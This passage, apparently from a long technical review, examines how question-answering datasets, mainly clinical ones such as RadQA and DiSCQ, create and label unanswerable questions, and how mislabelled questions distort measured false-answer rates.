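Davis gives a similar example from research on images. Blind people used an app called VizWiz to photograph something and ask about it, and 28% of their questions couldn't be answered from the photograph. Many of the photographs were poor because the users couldn't check them. A researcher choosing good pictures from the web would never have come across this problem.

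In TyDi QA, the share of unanswerable questions depends both on what people ask and on how well the search engine chose the article. Asai and Choi sorted the causes of unanswerability by hand and found that a poorly chosen article was often the reason.

### Comparing written and natural questions

In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi tested how well models could predict whether a question had an answer. They gave one model only the question. They also ran full question-answering systems, which read both the question and the source, and recorded whether each system answered or abstained. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and the score for always choosing the most common label.

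| Dataset | Most common label | Question only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |

The wording of SQuAD 2.0's written questions reveals about as much about answerability as the wording of the natural questions in Natural Questions and TyDi QA, judged by how much a model that sees only the question improves on choosing the most common label. The improvement is 13.0 points on SQuAD 2.0, 13.8 on Natural Questions and 12.0 on TyDi QA. The model's raw score is lowest on SQuAD 2.0, and Asai and Choi suggest that the crowdworkers succeeded in making their questions look answerable. But much of the difference in raw scores arises because the most common label makes up a smaller share of SQuAD 2.0.

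Reading the source helps more on SQuAD 2.0, where it adds 31.1 points, than on Natural Questions (9.8) or TyDi QA (9.2). In SQuAD 2.0, a system can compare the question with one short paragraph and find the swapped name or the added condition. In the other two datasets, it has to search a whole article, averaging 131 paragraphs in Natural Questions and 41 in TyDi QA, and the article may answer part of the question.

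Some clues in the natural questions are legitimate reasons to abstain. Asai and Choi looked at 50 questions from Natural Questions that both kinds of model had classified correctly. About a third were too vague or weren't valid questions. Another 13% contained a telltale phrase, as in "which of the following would result in an snp?", where the searcher had left out the list of options. Abstaining on these questions doesn't show that a system can detect when an article lacks the answer.

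Some of the gap between the datasets may come from the systems, because Asai and Choi used a different system for each, and the one for TyDi QA was only a baseline. Disagreement between annotators also limits the scores. Two annotators of Natural Questions agree on whether a question has an answer only 78.9% of the time, which is less often than the full system agrees with the label. Annotators of TyDi QA agree 86.9% of the time, so a better system would have more room to improve there.

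### Deleting the answer from the source

Researchers make matched pairs by keeping each question and deleting the fact that answers it from a copy of the source. Each question then appears once with an answer and once without, so a model that sees only the question can't do better than chance at predicting whether it is answerable.

The difficulty is removing every mention of the fact. In the invented X-ray report, deleting "No pneumothorax" makes the question about a pneumothorax unanswerable. But the catheter's position appears in both the Findings and the Impression, so deleting only one of those sentences leaves a question about it answerable.

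Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, turned this problem into a measurement. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, each of which gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and then asks the solver to translate new ones. Their Question Damage Score predicts how many questions become unanswerable if someone deletes a given example. Let *S*(*j*) be the words that occur in example *j* and in no other example, and let *F*(*r*) be the words from the examples that also occur in question *r* or its official answer. Then

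*D*(*j*) = the number of questions *r* for which *F*(*r*) and *S*(*j*) have at least one word in common.

In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only the third example contains the word *hoti* ("is"). Two questions need that word, so removing the third example makes them unanswerable. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example has a score above zero. In the other seven, every example is redundant by this measure.

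For each puzzle, Majmudar and Filatova made one version without a randomly chosen example and one without the highest-scoring example. They gave these 106 altered puzzles to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and told them to abstain on anything the puzzle did not support. Excluding puzzles on which a model had already abstained before the deletion, GPT-5.4 never abstained, Gemini abstained on two puzzles and Claude on 21. Claude's abstentions depended little on which example was removed, since 10 followed a random deletion and 11 a targeted one.

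Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle even rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the removal of an example that Gemini had labeled necessary in a separate test. The puzzles are public, so the models may have memorized the answers. They may also have worked them out, because the score treats each word as a unit and a solver can sometimes rebuild a missing word from parts that appear elsewhere. Majmudar and Filatova therefore don't claim that every question with a positive score is unanswerable.

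Prior knowledge is a problem for deletion in ordinary text too. In *SELD* (2026), models often answered questions correctly from the full text, then gave the same answers after the supporting text was deleted. On one dataset, this happened for 18.3% to 22.4% of the questions that the models had answered correctly and for which they gave a usable reply to the shortened version. The experiments also include a control that deletes an unimportant passage of the same length, to measure how much of the effect comes from shortening the text.

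Deleting evidence can also leave a sign that something is missing, and a model may abstain because of that sign. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested whether a language model would abstain when clinical notes lacked the evidence for the timing of an event. The model abstained on all 1,000 notes with the evidence removed, but on only 66.9% in a milder condition that masked the cue to timing. It also abstained on all 579 notes that kept their full text but carried a notice of an omission. Without the notice, it had answered 58.9% of them. Real omissions, such as a dose that a doctor forgot to record, come with no notice, so a test that includes one may overestimate how well a model copes with real gaps.

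Researchers also differ in how much they delete:

- In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini lists the key facts in a medical exam question, picks the most informative one and rewrites the question without it. The remaining facts may still point to the right answer.
- *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removes the supporting passage and also other passages on the same topic, which makes it less likely that the answer survives somewhere else.
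- For documents of several pages, one method in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) hides half of the pages that contain evidence and crops the others at the midpoint.

The most extreme version is to delete the whole passage, which is easy but makes worse training data than keeping a passage that lacks the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained small classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a passage answers a question. In one set of classifiers' training data, unanswerable questions kept their original passages, such as a passage about the Eastern Bloc with a question about the Western Bloc. In the other set's data, the passage was blank. On new SQuAD 2.0 questions, the first set ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one more often than the second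 did, by 94.7% to 92.3% for one language model and 93.4% to 90.4% for the other.

These gains are modest, and not every kind of error decreased. When Zhang and colleagues used the classifiers to decide which answers to keep, the first set kept more correct answers but also more false ones. Part of the advantage may come from length rather than meaning, because blanking a passage changes both. On a second dataset, even a classifier given only the number of words did better when the training passages were left in.

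### Generating questions with a language model

Language models can write questions cheaply, which is attractive in medicine, where annotators are expensive. Bai and colleagues had a model read a radiology report and write five questions about it. In a separate step, the model looked for the answers in the report's Findings section and then in its Impression section. If it found no answer in a section, the question counted as unanswerable from that section. With GPT-4o, processing 64 reports cost about $1.26 and produced 640 questions, each labeled with an answer or "no answer".

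When given simple instructions, the model wrote simple questions. From the sentence "There is limited assessment for free air", it might generate "What is the assessment of air?" Bai and colleagues wanted questions like "Is there any evidence of gastrointestinal perforation?", which requires knowing that a hole in the gut may show up as free air in the abdomen. They therefore told the model not to use any words from the report. They also had it first summarise the report under fixed headings, then write questions from the summary.

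Training a smaller model on the harder questions from GPT-4o raised its overall score on RadQA's physician-written questions from 70.8 to 76.8. If we weight the published figures by the number of questions, the share of answerable questions on which the model found the right part of the report rose from about 66% to 77%. Its false-answer rate also rose, from about 16% to 23%, which the overall score doesn't show. This second change is less certain because results varied between training runs.

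The same breakdown supports Rajpurkar and colleagues' relevance requirement. After training on the simpler questions, the model correctly abstained on 94.3% of the unanswerable questions that shared no content words with the report, but on only 58.1% of those that shared some. Only 7% of the RadQA test questions were unanswerable and shared content words with the report, so a dataset of natural questions may contain few of the cases that are hardest for models.

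A language model's labels also need checking. When Bai and colleagues trained on the physicians' own questions, they got better results with the physicians' answers than with GPT-4o's, regardless of how many reports they used. Generated questions also can't show how often clinicians will ask for information that is missing from a report. In a sample of reports, about 27% of the physicians' questions were unanswerable, compared with 36% to 45% of GPT-4o's, depending on the instructions it was given.

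### What each method can measure

A hospital that wants to predict how many false answers a system will give in a week needs to know how often clinicians ask for something the notes do not contain. Only questions from people who have not seen the notes can show this. A system that answers 20% of unanswerable questions will give 10 false answers per 1,000 questions if 5% are unanswerable, and 100 if half are. The estimate is only useful if the researchers also chose the notes as the hospital would, because a poor search makes more questions unanswerable. But these natural questions are a poor way to find out why a system abstained, because the wording alone may have revealed that a question was unanswerable.

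Deletion is better for testing whether a system relies on the source. If a system gives the same dose after the dose is deleted from the note, it wasn't relying on the note. The test works only if the fact appears nowhere else in the source and the model doesn't already know it. Patient records tend to meet the second condition, since a model is unlikely to have learned one patient's potassium level in training, although it may still guess a normal value. The test can't show how often such gaps occur naturally, because the researchers created them.

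Questions written to mislead test whether a system can distinguish an answer from related text that does not answer the question, for example when a doctor asks about the left kidney and the report describes only the right one. Sulem and colleagues' results show that a good score on such questions does not guarantee a good score on questions about information the source simply omits, so a clinical test needs both kinds.

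Re-paired and rule-edited questions are useful mainly as a minimum standard. A system that fails on them has a serious problem, but one that passes may only have detected a change of topic or a familiar kind of edit. Language models can generate large numbers of questions for training, but until a clinician has checked the labels, testing on these questions mostly measures agreement with the model that labelled them.

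## What happens when clinicians may ask anything?

Two datasets published in 2022 let medical experts ask about patient records without having to check that the records held the answers. Lehman and colleagues built DiSCQ (Discharge Summary Clinical Questions) with experts who read discharge summaries and asked about what the summaries left out. In RadQA, by Soni and colleagues, experts wrote questions about radiology reports before seeing the radiologist's findings.

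### Taking over a patient

Lehman and colleagues wanted to collect the questions that come up at a handoff, when one doctor passes a patient to another. They recruited ten medical experts, ranging from senior medical students to practising doctors, and gave them discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Each expert read a summary line by line as if taking over the patient's care, and wrote down any question that might matter for future care, along with the words that prompted it, called the trigger. The experts could phrase questions however they liked, ask as many as they wanted, or skip a summary. The instructions encouraged every kind of question, whether or not the answer was in the record.

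One summary lists prostate cancer and an enlarged prostate in the patient's medical history. The expert asked, "Date of diagnosis? Any interventions done (RT [radiotherapy], surgery)?" The same list mentions hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, and the question about it was "Maintenance medications?" A new doctor would ordinarily want to know these things.

The experts wrote 2,029 questions about 114 summaries. The questions are short, averaging 4.4 tokens (roughly, words), compared with 7.8 in emrQA and 8.7 in CliniQG4QA. They are also more varied. Of the two-word sequences in DiSCQ's questions, 59% occur in only one question, compared with 24% for CliniQG4QA. In a sample of 100 DiSCQ questions, 22 fitted an emrQA template, but 17 of those fitted templates that are just the name of a problem or test followed by a question mark.

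Short questions often depend on context. In a sample from DiSCQ, 46% of questions made sense on their own, another 46% needed the trigger (the text that prompted the question), and 8% needed the whole sentence around it. "Maintenance medications?", for example, could be about any long-term illness. About half of DiSCQ would therefore be underspecified for a system that receives only the question and the summary.

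Most earlier researchers who trained programs to write questions tried to make sure that each question had an answer, but Lehman and colleagues chose not to. They argue that a system in real use has to recognise questions it cannot answer, and that unanswerable questions are valuable in training, both as difficult negative examples and to calibrate the system's confidence. The argument is sound, but a question can only serve as a negative example if somebody knows that it has no answer, and DiSCQ does not record whether its questions have answers.

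### Looking for the answers

A physician who helped create the dataset reviewed 100 of the questions and decided where to look for each answer. The physician would search only the notes for 56 questions, only structured data, such as tables of test results, for 20, and both for 21. The other three called for sources outside the record. These judgments do not show that the answers were there, but they suggest that a system limited to the notes would fail on nearly a quarter of the questions, however well it read them.

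Lehman and colleagues then tried to find answers automatically. They trained a BERT model for clinical text on emrQA, with some unanswerable questions added, and used it as follows:

1. The program put the trigger in front of the question, giving something like "With respect to hypothyroidism, maintenance medications?"
2. The model searched the rest of the discharge summary.
3. If no answer scored above a threshold, it searched the patient's earlier notes.
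4. The program returned the sentence containing the highest-scoring span.

The program always returned a sentence, even when every sentence in the notes looked equally unlikely to be the answer. Its false-answer rate was therefore 100% by design, although the paper argues for recognising unanswerable questions.

Medical experts judged that the returned sentence fully answered 7.5% of the human-written questions and partially answered another 15%. Of the answers the program found, 44% came from the rest of the same summary, and the other 56% came from nursing notes, radiology and ECG reports, and earlier summaries.

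Such a low success rate could mean that the model was poor or that the records did not contain the answers. To check, Lehman and colleagues searched the records for answers to 50 of the experts' questions for which the judges had rejected the model's sentence. They found answers to 18 (36%). If they had labelled a question unanswerable whenever the model failed, more than a third of those labels would have been wrong.

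The same check gives a rough idea of how often the record really has no answer. If the other 32 questions are typical of the program's failures, the record lacks an answer to roughly 40% to 50% of the experts' questions. Lehman and colleagues do not make this estimate, and it rests on a small sample. The range is wide partly because the judges did not rate answers to questions they found trivial or could not understand.

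Bardhan and colleagues' review lists DiSCQ as having zero unanswerable questions. This is misleading, because the dataset probably has hundreds that nobody has labelled.

### Asking before the report arrives

RadQA does have labels, because Soni and colleagues kept both the questions and the source within narrow limits. The two physicians who wrote the questions saw only the referral. One referral is for a 64-year-old man who recently had a heart attack and is now swollen and short of breath. It lists heart failure and effusions (fluid around the lungs) as the reasons for the examination. The question "Is there any sign of pleural effusion?" is directly about one of those reasons. "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?" is indirectly about heart failure, because an enlarged silhouette is one of its usual signs.

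The physicians had to write at least one question for each reason and could not combine several reasons in one question. Soni and colleagues also told them to vary the wording instead of always writing "Does the patient have…?" Both physicians wrote questions for all 1,009 reports, which came from 100 randomly chosen patients. After removing exact duplicates, the team had 3,074 questions.

The physicians did not see the full reports until then. For each question, they marked the shortest span that answered it in the Findings section and another in the Impression section, or recorded that there was none. They worked independently and then resolved their disagreements.

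Because the questions came first, their wording often has little in common with the report. One question about the man with the heart attack is "Are there any infiltrates in the lung?", but his report contains neither "infiltrates" nor "lung". The physicians marked "diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities" as the answer, since infiltrates (fluid or other material in the lung tissue) show up on an X-ray as opacities. Answers are also longer than in emrQA, with a median of seven tokens compared with two, because they are phrases and not just a drug name or a dose.

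RadQA's physicians had less freedom than DiSCQ's experts. They could ask only about the reasons for the examination, which the radiologist had also read before writing the report. A radiologist asked to check for effusions will usually mention them, even if only to say that there are none. DiSCQ's experts asked about whatever the summary's author had not thought to include. Unanswerable questions should therefore be rarer in RadQA, and they seem to be.

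### How many RadQA questions are unanswerable?

Soni and colleagues count 1,754 of 6,148 questions as unanswerable, or 28.5%. However, the total includes every question twice, once with each section of the report as the source. The question about the man's heart, which only the Findings section answers, therefore counts once as unanswerable even though the report answers it.

A question that neither section answers counts twice, so there can be at most 877 of them, again 28.5% of the 3,074 distinct questions. Each question that only one section answers lowers that number. A doctor with the whole report would therefore lack an answer less often than the published figure suggests.

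In the test set, Sinha and McDonald count 154 unanswerable questions out of 614, or 25.1%. These 614 are also pairs of a question and a section, so the share is lower because the test set has different patients, not because the questions were counted differently. The file has 894 rows because 280 answerable questions appear twice, once with each physician's answer, so counting rows would give a share of only 17.2%.

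| What is counted | Unanswerable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question and section, whole dataset | 1,754 of 6,148 | 28.5% |
| Question and whole report, whole dataset | at most 877 of 3,074 | at most 28.5% |
| Question and section, test file | 154 of 614 | 25.1% |
| Rows in the test file | 154 of 894 | 17.2% |

The choice between counting pairs and counting rows affects scores as well as descriptions. A system that always abstains would score 25.1 on the test file if each pair counts once and 17.2 if each row does.

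### The first scores, and a model that would not answer

Soni and colleagues tested two models on RadQA: BERT, and BERT-MIMIC, a version further trained on MIMIC-III notes. They then used different combinations of datasets to train each model to answer questions. The table gives F1 scores for BERT-MIMIC, which did better than BERT in most cases.

| Question-answering data used in training | Development set | Test set |
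|---|---|---|
| emrQA | 24.92 | 35.21 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42.81 | 40.37 |
| RadQA | 65.85 | 60.08 |
| emrQA, then RadQA | 67.97 | 61.60 |
| SQuAD 2.0, then RadQA | 69.42 | 63.55 |
| Average of the two physicians | 86.74 | 84.52 |

Training a model on SQuAD 2.0's Wikipedia questions before training it on RadQA helped more than starting with emrQA's clinical questions. Soni and colleagues suggest this is because people wrote SQuAD's questions, while a program generated emrQA's. But SQuAD 2.0 also contains unanswerable questions and emrQA does not, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

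The paper's abstract compares the best model with a "best human performance" of 90.31, which is one physician's score on the test set; the other physician scored 78.72. Over the whole dataset the two scored nearly the same, 83.18 and 83.76, so their average is a fairer comparison.

The strangest result is in the first row, where a model trained only on emrQA marked essentially all the questions as unanswerable, according to Soni and colleagues. emrQA guarantees an answer to every question, so a model trained only on it ought to answer everything. The scores are consistent with this result, because the model's F1 equals its exact-match score, which gives credit only for reproducing the reference answer exactly. F1 is nearly always higher when a model returns spans, since some of them will be partly right. If the model always abstains, it gets either full credit or none on each question, so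 both scores equal the share of unanswerable questions.

Soni and colleagues explain that after the model runs, another program uses its probabilities to determine whether to return a span or abstain. The emrQA model had learned to find drug names and doses in discharge summaries, and it may have given low probabilities to everything in a radiology report. When the team turned off the option to abstain, the model's score fell further, so abstaining had not withheld many good answers.

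Another possible cause is how BERT reads long texts. These models could take in only 384 tokens at a time, so they read longer texts in overlapping windows, each starting 128 tokens after the one before. An emrQA note averages 1,394 tokens, which makes about nine windows, and a short answer will appear in at most three of them. The usual training code for BERT trains a model to return no answer for the others. If Soni and colleagues used that code, their model was often trained to abstain, even though every emrQA question has an answer somewhere in its note. Whatever the cause, the model had not learned to tell when a report lacks an answer, since it abstained just as readily when the answer was there.

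These scores also suggest that the development and test sets were swapped between the paper and the release. The plain BERT model trained on emrQA scored 25.08 on the paper's development set and 35.21 on its test set. 25.08% is 154 out of 614, the share that Sinha and McDonald found in the released test file. The released development file should have 656 pairs, judging by the sizes of the other files, and 35.21% is 231 out of 656.

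If so, some comparisons with later models are inaccurate. *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Al Nahian and Kavuluru, 2024) reports beating the previous best result on RadQA by 12 to 15 points, using the released test file. If its baseline was the RadQA paper's test score of 63.55, about six points of that gain are due to the switch, because BERT-MIMIC had already scored 69.42 on what appear to be the same questions. Later models have still improved. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports an F1 of 74.5 for a model trained from scratch on MIMIC notes, and 70.0 for a model of the same size trained on general text.

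### Unanswerable questions without a clinician

Bardhan and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2023 and found 14 question-answering datasets based on clinical notes. Only four, including RadQA, had questions labelled as unanswerable. Another of the four has just 15 questions, five of them unanswerable, and a third has 29,273 questions that medical students wrote about brain scan reports.

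The fourth is RxWhyQA, which shows that a dataset can have many unanswerable questions without any clinician asking them. Moon, He and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Extractive Clinical Question-Answering With Multianswer and Multifocus Questions*. They started from 505 discharge summaries in which earlier annotators had marked drugs and the reasons for prescribing them. Where an annotator had linked morphine to pain, a program generated the question "Why was morphine prescribed to the patient?" with the answer "pain". Where a drug had no reason attached, as in a line that gives only an antidepressant's name, dose and schedule, the program generated the same kind of question and labelled it unanswerable. Of the 96,939 questions, 46,278 (48%) were unanswerable.

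Doctors often leave out the reason for a prescription, so these questions reflect a real kind of omission. They are also fairly easy to spot, because in 90% of cases the drug and the reason are in the same sentence or in neighbouring ones, often joined by a phrase such as "as needed for". A model can therefore do well by checking a few words on either side of the drug.

It can also learn from the drug's name. The five most common drugs in the answerable questions do not overlap with the five most common in the unanswerable ones. Moon and colleagues suggest that some drugs need no explanation, and docusate, a laxative that hospitals give routinely, tops the unanswerable list. Penicillins are on it too, probably because many summaries name them under allergies, in which case asking why the doctor prescribed them has a false premise.

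Consistent with this, the baseline model's best F1 was 93 on the unanswerable questions, but only 54 on questions with one answer and 43 on questions with several. The unanswerable questions, which make up about half of the dataset, raised its overall score to 72.

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a dataset of conversations about a patient's discharge summaries, generates questions with a prompt that requires the person asking not to know the answer already. The prompt bans questions like "What critical finding was discovered…", which reveals that there was one, and recommends "Was there any finding of concern on that evaluation?" instead. This makes the questions sound more natural, but it also removes a source of unanswerable ones. If the evaluation found nothing of concern, the banned question has a false premise, while the recommended one can be answered "no". A rule about wording also can't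 reproduce the unanswerable questions that come up when the person asking hasn't read the notes.

### Whether the freedom is worth the cost

DiSCQ and RadQA include kinds of questions that datasets leave out when they guarantee that every question has an answer in the source. Doctors ask when an illness began, what treatment the patient has already had and whether anything has changed since the last scan. They ask in fragments, using words that the notes may not contain.

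The main drawback of letting clinicians ask anything is that DiSCQ has no reference answers, so nobody can calculate a false-answer rate or an over-abstention rate for it. Researchers can still use the questions if clinicians mark each system's replies by hand, as Kweon and colleagues arranged for 300 questions, but clinicians have to repeat the marking for every new system.

Labelling DiSCQ once would be better. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which physicians trained in searching electronic records took 8.3 minutes on average to answer a question. At that rate, one physician would need about 280 hours for all 2,029 questions, and a second opinion on each would double that time. Unanswerable questions would probably take longer than average. RadQA avoided most of this work by using sources that average 274 tokens, which a physician can read in full in a minute or two.

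A separate problem is that experts disagree about what to ask. Two experts read about half of DiSCQ's summaries, and Lehman and colleagues compared the words each had highlighted as triggers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.08. This somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. In one summary, one expert highlighted a high blood pressure reading and another highlighted the word "Hypertension", but both asked about the patient's normal blood pressure.

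Lehman and colleagues also point out that information most experts consider important would probably be in the summary already. The information left out matters to some doctors and not to others. Low agreement therefore doesn't imply careless work, but it does mean that ten experts give only a partial picture of what clinicians want to know. If a hospital used DiSCQ to predict how often its own doctors would ask for missing information, the prediction could be far off.

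Clinicians who may ask anything also ask some poor questions. Other experts checked whether each question was understandable, relevant to its trigger, useful for the patient's care and not already answered by the sentence that prompted it, without knowing whether a person or a program had written it. Of the experts' own questions, 80.5% met all four criteria. Questions from T0, a language model that Lehman and colleagues trained on DiSCQ, met them 62.5% of the time when an expert had chosen the trigger, but only 41% when a program had. Today's models would surely write better questions than T0 did. Choosing what to ask about may remain difficult to automate, because the experts agreed so little that there is no single right choice for a model to learn.

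## How reliable is the label "unanswerable"?

Researchers use "unanswerable" labels to calculate a false-answer rate. Some of these labels are wrong, and others depend on how much of the source the annotators searched and how much they were willing to infer from it.

### Why absence is hard to establish

To be sure a question is unanswerable, an annotator would have to rule out every passage and every combination of passages, since two facts in different places may together give the answer. An article in Natural Questions averages 131 paragraphs, which makes 8,515 pairs. Annotators don't check them all, and the instructions for Natural Questions and TyDi QA don't require it. According to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, annotators mark a question unanswerable if no single paragraph has enough information. This keeps the work manageable, but some questions get the label even though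 the article as a whole answers them.

Clinical notes are shorter but repetitive. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) needed notes that definitely lacked a particular fact. Of the facts they mapped, 32% appeared in more than one place. A panel of models approved only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. Most of the rest failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. A second full statement of a fact is nearly always under a different heading, so an annotator who checks only the obvious section can miss it.

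Some evidence suggests that people easily agree when a question has no answer. In *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026), annotators judged whether later parts of a dialogue answered the questions it might raise. They agreed most often when the answer never came, and disagreed more about whether an answer was partial or full. But annotators can agree on a wrong label if they all overlook the sentence that contains the answer.

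### Why 800 questions had no answer

Asai and Choi examined 450 questions from Natural Questions and 350 Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu questions from TyDi QA. They chose only questions for which none of the original annotators had found an answer. They and five native speakers then recorded why each question was unanswerable and searched the web for an answer. The TyDi QA column below combines the five languages.

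| Reason | Example | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval miss: a simple fact | When did season 2 of *This Is Us* come out on DVD? | 25% | 61% |
| Retrieval miss: a longer explanation | How does a Bernese mountain dog differ from a Swiss mountain dog? | 20% | 7% |
| Retrieval miss: several pieces of evidence | How many Indian states have an international border? | 6% | 15% |
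| Invalid question | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 38% | 8% |
| False premise | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008? (None did.) | 3% | 2% |
| Missed answer | Who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*? | 8% | 7% |

In a retrieval miss, the question is valid but no single paragraph of the article answers it. In the last row, the article contains the answer (Vivica A. Fox), but the annotators overlooked it. Annotators overlooked the answer to about 60 of the 800 questions, and the share ranged from 1% in Korean to 18% in Bengali.

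These misses are surprising because five annotators labeled each question in this part of Natural Questions, and all five had agreed that these questions were unanswerable. If half the questions had answers and annotators missed them independently, each annotator would have to miss about 60% of the answers for 8% of the unanimous "unanswerable" labels to be wrong. More likely, some answers are hard for everyone to find. Asai and Choi note that misses were more common when annotators had to skim long documents.

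They also found answers to 319 of the 800 questions (40%) outside the paragraphs the annotators had searched. For Natural Questions, 76% of these answers came from websites other than Wikipedia. For TyDi QA, 55% came from a different Wikipedia article. These questions are still unanswerable from the source they came with. However, another 23% of the TyDi QA answers were in a table or information box on the same page. TyDi QA keeps only the paragraphs, so the label is correct for the dataset's copy of the article but not for the page a reader would see.

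### How often annotators agree

Two annotators agree on whether a question is answerable 78.9% of the time in Natural Questions and 86.9% of the time in TyDi QA. Some of this agreement is chance, because two people labelling at random in the usual proportions would agree on about half the questions. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.56 for Natural Questions and 0.73 for TyDi QA. Agreement with the majority label is higher, at 85.6% and 94.0%, but each annotator's own label counts towards the majority, which raises these figures.

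Crowdworkers can agree less often. In *Conversations with Documents. An Exploration of Document-Centered Assistance* (2020), three workers judged each question, and all three agreed on whether the document answered it for only 52% of questions. On average, then, two workers agreed about 68% of the time. The paper calls this good agreement, which seems generous when two workers labeling at random would agree 50% of the time.

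Clinicians also disagree about whether there is anything to answer. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, two annotators completed the same questionnaire for ten reports. They disagreed about whether 139 questions (24%) were relevant to the report. Their answers agreed on 92.1% of the 443 questions that both completed. Relevance isn't quite the same as answerability, but the annotators disagreed more often about whether to answer a question than about what the answer was.

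### Fluid and consolidation in RadQA

Soni and colleagues reviewed 100 RadQA questions on which their two physicians had disagreed. The most common type of disagreement, with 27 cases, was that one physician had marked an answer and the other had marked none. The others were mainly about how much text to include. The physicians had marked exactly the same thing for about half the questions in the full dataset. If the 100 are typical of the other half, the physicians disagreed about answerability on roughly 13% of all questions, a rate similar to that of TyDi QA's annotators.

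The disputed span for the question about fluid in the pulmonary interstitial spaces was "pleural fluid layering on the right". Pleural fluid is outside the lung, and a patient can have either kind of fluid without the other, so the phrase doesn't support a yes or a no. The physicians decided the question was unanswerable.

The agreed answer to the question about consolidated lungs was "patchy opacities at both lung bases". In consolidation, fluid or other material replaces the air in part of the lung, which shows up as an opacity. Collapsed lung tissue can also show up as an opacity, so the radiology report doesn't establish consolidation. The radiologist had also written "apparent patchy opacities", and the agreed answer leaves out "apparent", which was a hedge.

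Soni and colleagues don't explain why the two decisions differed. A plausible reason is that pleural fluid is in the wrong place, while an opacity is in the right place and may be what the question is about. A clinician who asked about consolidation would want to know about the opacities. But an annotator who required the report to entail a yes or a no would have labelled both questions unanswerable.

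The physicians made a similar distinction for the man with the heart attack. They accepted "pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lung tissue) in the Impression section as an answer about infiltrates, but did not accept heart failure as an answer about an enlarged heart. A system that made this distinction slightly differently would lose marks without having misread the report.

### When a note doesn't mention something

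A finding may be missing from a note because the patient didn't have it, nobody checked for it, someone recorded it elsewhere, or the patient had it but it was too familiar to mention.

Whether a question is unanswerable can depend on which document is used as the source. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* examined the records of 79 patients with no documented allergy. Of these, 78 had a statement of no known allergy on the drug chart, but only 19 had one in the clinical notes. For most of these patients, "Does the patient have any drug allergies?" was therefore unanswerable from the notes but answerable from the chart.

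Sometimes no document records the negative finding. The systematic review *The gap between guidelines and clinical practice in cancer-related fatigue management* found that, in the studies that checked, no clinical record stated that a patient did not have fatigue. In *Completeness and Interpretability of Inpatient Pharmacist Documentation for Patients With Physician-Documented Asthma*, the free-text field didn't distinguish between problems the pharmacist had ruled out and problems nobody had assessed.

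Reports also leave out findings that are present. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist compared 40 chest X-rays with their reports and found fluid around the lungs, emphysema and enlarged hearts that the reports did not describe. Many of the omitted lung findings were covered only by the phrase "stable findings". A doctor who has the previous report can use that phrase, but if a dataset supplies only one report, questions about those findings are unanswerable.

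Doctors don't agree on what an omission from a radiology report means. Mehta, Assimacopoulos and colleagues (2019) asked, in *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, whether leaving out an organ implies that the radiologist hadn't looked at it closely. Of 103 clinicians, 63% agreed, as did three of the seven radiologists. The sample is small and few of those invited took part, but a rule that treats every omission as a normal finding would conflict with the way many of these clinicians read reports.

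A short calculation gives the conditions under which an omission is good evidence. Let *p* be the share of patients who have a finding, *m* the chance that the author mentions it when it is present, and *n* the chance that the author records its absence when it is not. Among the notes that leave it out, the share of patients who have it is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *n*)].

An omission can make a finding less likely or more likely, depending on what authors usually record. Suppose 10% of patients have the finding, and authors record its absence in 20% of the patients who don't. If they mention 95% of the cases, an omission lowers the chance that the patient has it from 10% to 0.7%. If they mention only 30%, the chance falls only to 8.9%. But if they mention 95% of the cases and also record 98.7% of the absences, as on the Pakistani drug charts, an omission raises the chance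 to about 30%, because a blank usually means that nobody filled in the form.

A 2008 research challenge dealt with this by labelling the same discharge summaries twice. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* describes the first set of labels, in which experts used only explicit information to mark obesity-related diseases as present, absent, questionable or unmentioned. The second set was for predicting whether a patient had a disease when the summary gave no explicit evidence. *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* explains that this set had no "unmentioned" label. If a summary didn't mention gout, the question of whether the patient had it was unanswerable in the first set, but in the second the expert had to use their best judgement. Both sets are useful, but a system trained on one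 will appear to make mistakes when tested on the other.

### The effect on a false-answer rate

If a share *e* of the questions labelled unanswerable actually have answers, then

measured FAR = (1 − *e*) × true FAR + *e* × *a*,

where *a* is the share of those mislabelled questions that the system answers. Take *e* to be 7%, the share that Rajpurkar and colleagues found in their SQuAD 2.0 sample. A perfect system would abstain on every question that truly has no answer and answer the rest, so its measured rate would be 7%. RadQA's test set has 154 questions labelled unanswerable, so about 11 correct answers would count as false. A system could score 0% only by abstaining on questions that the source answers.

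Sinha and McDonald tested 13 language models on those 154 questions. The table shows estimated true rates for the model with the lowest measured false-answer rate and one of the two with the highest, assuming 7% of the labels are wrong.

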